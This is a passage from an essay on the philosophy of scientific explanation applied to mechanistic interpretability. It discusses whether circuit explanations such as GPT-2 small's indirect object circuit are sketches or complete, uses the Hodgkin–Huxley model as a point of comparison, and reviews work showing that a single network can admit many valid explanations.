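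Whether an explanation that omits the hardware is incomplete depends on where the field's descriptions bottom out. If neural network researchers treat weights and activations as basic, as molecular biologists treat the repulsion of like charges, then an explanation that reaches them without skipping a step is complete. But the field hasn't settled on a stopping point. Cammarata and colleagues went down to individual weights, while Wang and colleagues mostly stopped at whole attention heads.

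"Schema" may be a better word than "sketch" for an explanation that leaves out only the hardware, since researchers could supply the missing detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that we already know essentially everything, formally speaking, about how networks are implemented, from the matrix multiplications to the chips that perform them. Piccinini and Craver, whom Rabiza follows, use "sketch" more broadly than Machamer and colleagues did, for functional analyses that omit structure, whether or not the structure is known. This difference seldom matters for psychology, because neuroscientists often don't know the structure either, but it matters for neural networks because engineers know the hardware well and much of the computation is still not understood.

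A circuit explanation can still be a sketch when researchers can look up every weight, because they may not know what the weights do together. Nobody can yet explain this for the Backup Name Mover Heads, even though all of their weights are public. So an explanation of the indirect object circuit can be a schema with respect to hardware and a sketch with respect to some of its heads.

Sometimes the hardware does matter. Rabiza mentions running a large language model on a smartphone, and self-driving cars whose hardware is inadequate for image recognition. An explanation of why such a car reacted too late may have a gap if it leaves out the processor.

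Rumana offers a more general way to tell when structure matters. Some explanations are contrastive. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, for example, it is enough to say that his drink contained poison. An explanation of his death with no contrast would have to include everything that made a difference to it. Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver's argument only for individual events explained without a contrast.

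Rumana gives the example of a 1969 study in which Sternberg asked people whether a number had appeared on a list they had just seen. They took equally long whether or not it had, which suggests that they checked the whole list before answering. Checking the whole list explains why finding a match didn't make them faster, even if we don't know which neurons did the checking.

Most questions about circuits are contrastive too. An explanation of why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" rather than "John" can leave out the chip, because the model would have given the same answer on any chip that runs it correctly. The chip matters for a full account of one particular run, including how long it took and how much electricity it used.

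### Parts, levels and unbroken chains

Other philosophical work on neural networks focuses more on the computation than on the hardware. Kästner and Crook want researchers to uncover a network's functional organization, meaning its relevant parts and how their activities fit together. They don't use the terms "sketch" and "schema". They also don't think researchers have to explain a network all the way down to its parameters, because a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough.

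One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that only highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the label affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. In Craver's terms, this finding could be a pragmatically complete explanation of the mistake, though it leaves most of CLIP unexplained.

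Before judging whether a description is complete, we also have to decide which parts it should describe. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a network. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as one simple activity or as a mechanism made of ion channels, depending on what they want to know, and neither level is more real or more mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. They use the word "sketches" only in passing, for rough ideas about a mechanism that come from studying behaviour.

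A study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which Rabiza also discusses, shows that researchers can choose how finely to describe a network. They broke down one layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Using fewer features gives a coarser picture, while using more reveals finer distinctions. If Williams and colleagues are right, no number of features gives the one complete description of the layer, and an explanation can be complete only at a chosen level and for a chosen question.

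This freedom doesn't make every explanation acceptable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research teams that studied the same task and produced explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Those explanations can't both be true, even though descriptions at different levels can be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set the strictest requirement. They define mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies circuits, as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the network rather than the software system around it, refer to real things inside the network, make testable predictions, and give "a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, without any unexplained gaps". The last condition is close to what Machamer and colleagues call productive continuity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi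 don't use the terms "sketch" and "schema".

They also propose a measure they call explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation implies that layer i should have activations sᵢ, and the network's actual activations are xᵢ. The explanation is faithful to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer, for the inputs in question. A circuit that reached the right answer in the wrong way could pass Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test but would fail this one.

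Taken literally, the no-gaps condition would disqualify many published circuits, including the 2022 indirect object circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may not intend this, since they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and say that the precision we need depends on what we want to do with the explanation. But their definition has only two categories, valid and invalid, and the indirect object circuit doesn't fit either well. It is better described as a sketch, because Wang and colleagues explained some steps and not others.

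### Whether a complete explanation is attainable

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could explain a whole network without gaps. According to Rabiza, Kostić considers complete knowledge of a network's components, activities and organization practically unattainable because the network is so complex. Creel, whom Rabiza also quotes, argues that we learn too little from a map of a program's parts when the parts are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as neurons are.

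Rabiza replies to Creel that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits and features, but accepts that they may only ever explain small subsystems. The language model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer, while GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

Kästner and Crook are more optimistic. They argue that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so nobody has to examine its billions of parameters one at a time. InceptionV1, for example, has many neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and one description can cover them all. Researchers may also be able to automate some of the work. Unlike neuroscientists, they know every connection in the network and can perform any experiment on it with perfect precision.

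These replies deal with the size of networks, but a network might also not divide neatly into parts. In what philosophers call a non-decomposable system, each component's behaviour depends heavily on its interactions with many others, so describing the components one by one and combining the descriptions would be misleading. For such systems, Rabiza suggests explanations based on the overall pattern of connections. Such an explanation might not be a sketch, because specifying what each part does wouldn't improve it.

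Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and think we can only find out how far a network divides by trying. The curve circuit divides neatly enough for one person to rebuild it by hand. The indirect object circuit, which has backup heads and did poorly on the harder completeness test, divides less neatly. The model's parts may be too entangled to describe separately, or Wang and colleagues may just have missed some of them.

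There may also be gaps that no human could fill. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks use "alien concepts", which affect what the network does but which people could never understand, even with good explanations and a lot of effort. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They present this as a conjecture that the whole field depends on, and leave the arguments for and against it to future work. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect such concepts, because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things. But if a network did use them, some explanations of it would remain sketches forever, even though researchers can read all its weights.

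## Whether filling in a sketch makes a better explanation

Some gaps may not be worth filling because the missing detail is irrelevant to the question being asked. An explanation with no gaps may still describe a mechanism that the system doesn't use.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley model

Philosophers have argued about missing detail mostly over one example, a mathematical model of the nerve impulse. A resting nerve cell has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting value. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this process, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid, an unusually thick nerve fibre. The main equation adds up the currents that cross the membrane:

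I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_L(V − V_L)

Here, I is the total current and V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term covers the charge that builds up on the membrane, and the others cover potassium ions, sodium ions and a small leak of other ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily ions cross when the membrane is fully open to them, and each bracket gives the force that drives them. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time. For example, if n is 0.5, n⁴ is about 0.06, so the potassium conductance is about 6% of its maximum.

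Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the size, shape and speed of the impulse very accurately. But they had chosen their formulas for n, m and h because these fitted the measurements and were easy to calculate with. They speculated that n⁴ might reflect four particles that must all be in place before potassium can cross the membrane. They also warned that the model's success was no evidence for this, since equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse just as well.

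Craver concludes that the equations alone predicted the impulse without explaining it, much as Ptolemy's epicycles predicted where the planets would appear. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley's knowledge of ions and currents gave them a partial explanation, but he thinks the rest came only when biologists discovered how channel proteins open and close. The difference matters to him for a practical reason, which is that someone who knows the mechanism can also say when the usual pattern will fail. He cites an experiment in which three of seven chimpanzees learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube from the side that avoided a trap in its floor. When the psychologist Daniel Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept using the same side.

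Levy (2013) argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that this misjudges what the model was for. The model explains how events at a great many molecules add up to an impulse in the whole cell, though it contributes little to explaining how a single molecule lets ions through. It needs only a few assumptions to do this. The membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or closed. Each opens at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage and not on the other gates. With enough gates the randomness averages out, so the conductance of the whole membrane is the sum of the conductances of the open gates, whatever the gates are made of.

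Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. In a rival mechanism, molecules carry ions across the membrane, which would leave an electrical trace. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this trace and found none. They also found that temperature changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as expected if the same number of gates opened faster. Much stronger evidence came when researchers learned to record from single channels in the late 1970s. In recordings that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980, the current through one sodium channel switches on and off in random steps, and several hundred such currents add up to something like the current of a whole cell. Levy points out that researchers could confirm this without knowing the structure of a channel.

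Hodgkin and Huxley's words support both philosophers. They called their equations "an empirical description", but they also called the permeability changes they had found "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. By Craver's own rule, the question determines which facts are relevant. The 1952 model was therefore a sketch of how voltage opens a channel, but the channel structure it left out isn't needed to explain how thousands of channels produce an impulse.

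### More detail and more relevant detail

In 2011 the philosopher David Kaplan wrote that a more accurate and detailed model explains a phenomenon better, other things being equal. Taken literally, this would make a list of every atom in the squid's axon the best explanation of its impulses. It also makes removing detail seem to worsen an explanation. Yet a biologist who replaces one DNA sequence with "any DNA sequence" has learned something about protein synthesis, even though the new description is less detailed.

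In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver places mechanism descriptions on a continuum from sketches to complete descriptions. He describes the schemas in between as only partially understood, and counts movement towards the complete end as progress. Levy objects that scientists often leave detail out on purpose, because it would get in the way of understanding. Unlike a sketch, a deliberate abstraction may not need filling in, even if nobody knows the detail it omits.

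Craver denies ever thinking that more detail was always better, according to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He and Kaplan published a full reply, "Are More Details Better?", in 2020. As Kohár and Krickel (2020) explain in *Compare and Contrast*, Craver and Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon, which they understand as a contrast like those Rumana describes.

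This deals with the list of atoms, since most facts about particular atoms make no difference to whether the cell fires. It only partly answers the charge that the continuum confuses abstraction with ignorance. A model that omits nothing relevant now counts as complete, however abstract it is. But a single scale shows only how much relevant detail is missing, not whether anyone knows it. The original distinction between schemas and sketches depends on whether anyone can supply the missing detail, but not on whether that detail matters, so it would make the 1952 model a sketch even for Levy's question. We therefore have to ask separately whether a missing detail matters and whether anyone knows it.

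| | The detail matters to the question | The detail doesn't matter to the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody knows it** | The processor, in explaining why a self-driving car reacted too late | The chip, in explaining why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" rather than "John" |
| **Nobody knows it** | What makes the Backup Name Mover Heads take over, in explaining how GPT-2 small copes with damage | The structure of channels in 1952, in explaining how many channels produce an impulse |

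Only a detail that matters and that nobody knows calls for new research.

To decide which details matter, we have to say exactly what the phenomenon is. Craver wants a full description to cover more than ordinary conditions. For the nerve impulse, it should include what prevents it, such as a poison that blocks sodium channels, and what alters it, such as the diameter of the cell. It should also include what happens under laboratory conditions that no living animal would meet, because these also reveal how the mechanism works.

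How much a circuit explanation leaves out also depends on the phenomenon it is meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that, for the 26 heads, it depends on whether the phenomenon includes the model's mistakes. It also depends on whether the phenomenon includes the model's behavior when researchers disable heads, which is an abnormal laboratory condition. The same explanation could be nearly complete for ordinary sentences but only a sketch of how the model works with heads disabled.

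Researchers can make almost any circuit complete by narrowing the phenomenon to the cases the circuit handles. They can prevent this by specifying the behaviour and the range of inputs before they look for the circuit.

Kohár and Krickel argue that Craver and Kaplan's reply needs changes, and that even the revised reply faces two challenges. First, it is unclear how to determine what is relevant to a contrast. Second, defenders have to show why they aren't committed to a "vertical" version of the claim that more detail is better, according to which an explanation improves every time it goes down a level. Kohár and Krickel offer answers to both, but Franklin-Hall had already raised a related difficulty.

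### Choosing the parts

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) asks how mechanists can tell good parts from bad ones. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons) when exposed to them. The textbook explanation describes membranes, channels and ions. Another explanation could instead divide the neuron into four chunks from one end to the other. The chemicals change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. Every step is true and causal, but nobody would accept this as an explanation.

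Quarter-neurons pass Craver's tests for whether a part is a real component. They exist in healthy cells, their relevant properties are as stable as the neuron's behaviour, and scientists can detect those properties with different instruments. They also pass his most elaborate test, mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the component can change the behaviour of the whole and that triggering the behaviour of the whole can change the component. Mechanists could insist on the parts that scientists in the field accept, but Franklin-Hall thinks that would only report what scientists do without explaining why it is right.

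An account of GPT-2 small can have the same problem. Suppose we divide its 12 layers into four blocks of three. The sentence about Mary and John changes the output of the first block, which changes the output of the second, and so on until the fourth produces "Mary". Altering any block can change the answer. This account explains almost nothing, even though it has productive continuity and leaves out none of the network.

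Craver's practical standard, that better explanations answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, does count against the four blocks. They don't show what would happen if someone disabled a Name Mover Head. But by this standard the lowest level seems best, since a description of every weight would answer more such questions than any circuit. Many mechanists want to stop one level below the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall replies that they can't say where that level is without first saying what counts as a component. They also need a reason to stop there, because if breaking the whole into parts adds explanatory power, breaking the parts down should add more.

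One reason to leave detail out of an explanation is that people can only handle so much, as Craver says of ideally complete descriptions. Levy's gates suggest another, since the structure of each gate made no difference to the answer. Neither reason provides a general rule for dividing a network into parts. Anyone who claims that a circuit explanation leaves nothing out therefore first has to specify which parts it describes and why those parts suit the question.

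### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation can have sensible parts and no gaps but still be false, as Watson's account of protein synthesis was. Rebuilding a mechanism, as one researcher did with the curve detectors, shows only that such a mechanism could produce the phenomenon. Further tests are needed to rule out other mechanisms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They then asked which logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR) the network used to do this, and where. XOR can be built in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

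They began with the method most circuit research follows, finding a circuit and then interpreting it. For every possible circuit, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, with every gate consistent with the ones before it. They found 45,543 ways in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

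One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its output is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count outputs above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only outputs above 0.7. The neuron itself doesn't determine which threshold to use, though the rest of the circuit may rule out one of the readings.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. This test is demanding because it checks what happens inside the network as well as its answers. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two could be matched to the neurons in 159 different ways, even after excluding matches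 that were narrower versions of others.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation, and the circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates.

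Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of these explanations can be true together. Two circuits can each be enough to compute XOR, just as GPT-2 small has spare heads that can copy a name, and they contradict each other only if someone calls each of them *the* mechanism. Two algorithms assigned to the same neurons are harder to reconcile. Perhaps one is right and the tests don't show which, or perhaps the network works with continuous numbers and no division into gates is uniquely correct.

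XOR also has only four input combinations, so few cases could distinguish the explanations, while a language model has vastly more possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that anyone who thinks so must show why. Their own results give little reason to expect size alone to help.

These results make it harder to move from a how-possibly to a how-actually model. Researchers usually make that move by testing a conjecture, but if several conflicting explanations pass the same test, however demanding, passing shows only that each is still possible. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may count as how-actually models if the term just means a true model, though nobody can tell which, and none count if the evidence has to single one out. Filling in more detail wouldn't help, because the interpretations already assign a gate to every neuron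 they use.

### Narrowing the field

Hodgkin had the same trouble with the nerve impulse. He later recalled realizing that electrical measurements alone could give only very general information about the kind of system involved. Recordings from single channels then settled questions that more whole-cell measurements could not, because they provided a different kind of evidence.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate identifiability with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet tells them apart. Similarly, experiments on a network narrow the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a set whose members those experiments can't distinguish. An explanation is identifiable to the extent that the evidence shrinks this class. To reach a stronger conclusion, researchers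 need an experiment for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

They sort claims into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Associations: does the activity of these heads go along with the behaviour?
- Interventions: does changing the heads change the behaviour, on average?
- Counterfactuals: for this particular sentence, would the answer have been different if the heads had been different?

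Evidence of one kind doesn't establish a claim further down the list. If changing some heads changes the output on average, they can influence the behaviour, but the behaviour may not need them, and other heads may be able to do the same job. To show that a set of heads S was necessary for the answer to a sentence x₀, researchers would have to show that y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀), where the left side is the answer the model would have given with S switched off. They would need separate evidence to show that no other heads could do the job.

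Anyone can run GPT-2 small again on the same sentence with some heads disabled, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also requires deciding what stays fixed. Suppose we switch off the Name Movers. The model may still answer "Mary" if the backup heads are free to take over, but it may not if we hold them at their earlier values. Both experiments are legitimate, and they answer different questions about whether the Name Movers are necessary.

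In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, and they describe the mismatches as potential gaps, not errors. One of these verbs, "encodes", is also on Craver's list of filler terms, so using it can both hide a missing activity and overstate the evidence.

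Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass many kinds of test. They also consider no longer requiring a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and people who only want to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations.

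Joshi and colleagues reply that this works only within limits. Two explanations that do equally well on the examples researchers tried may not do equally well on new ones, so passing a test supports a wider conclusion only if explanations that would fail on new examples would also fail the test. But they agree that different purposes need different degrees of precision. To steer a model towards politeness, it may be enough to identify a group of dimensions that together carry the concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements.

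Another option is to claim only what the surviving explanations have in common. In GPT-2 small and similar models, "some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one" could be true even if researchers disagree about which heads do which job. Specifying the heads would make the explanation more informative if they were identified correctly, but each one specified is another claim that needs evidence.
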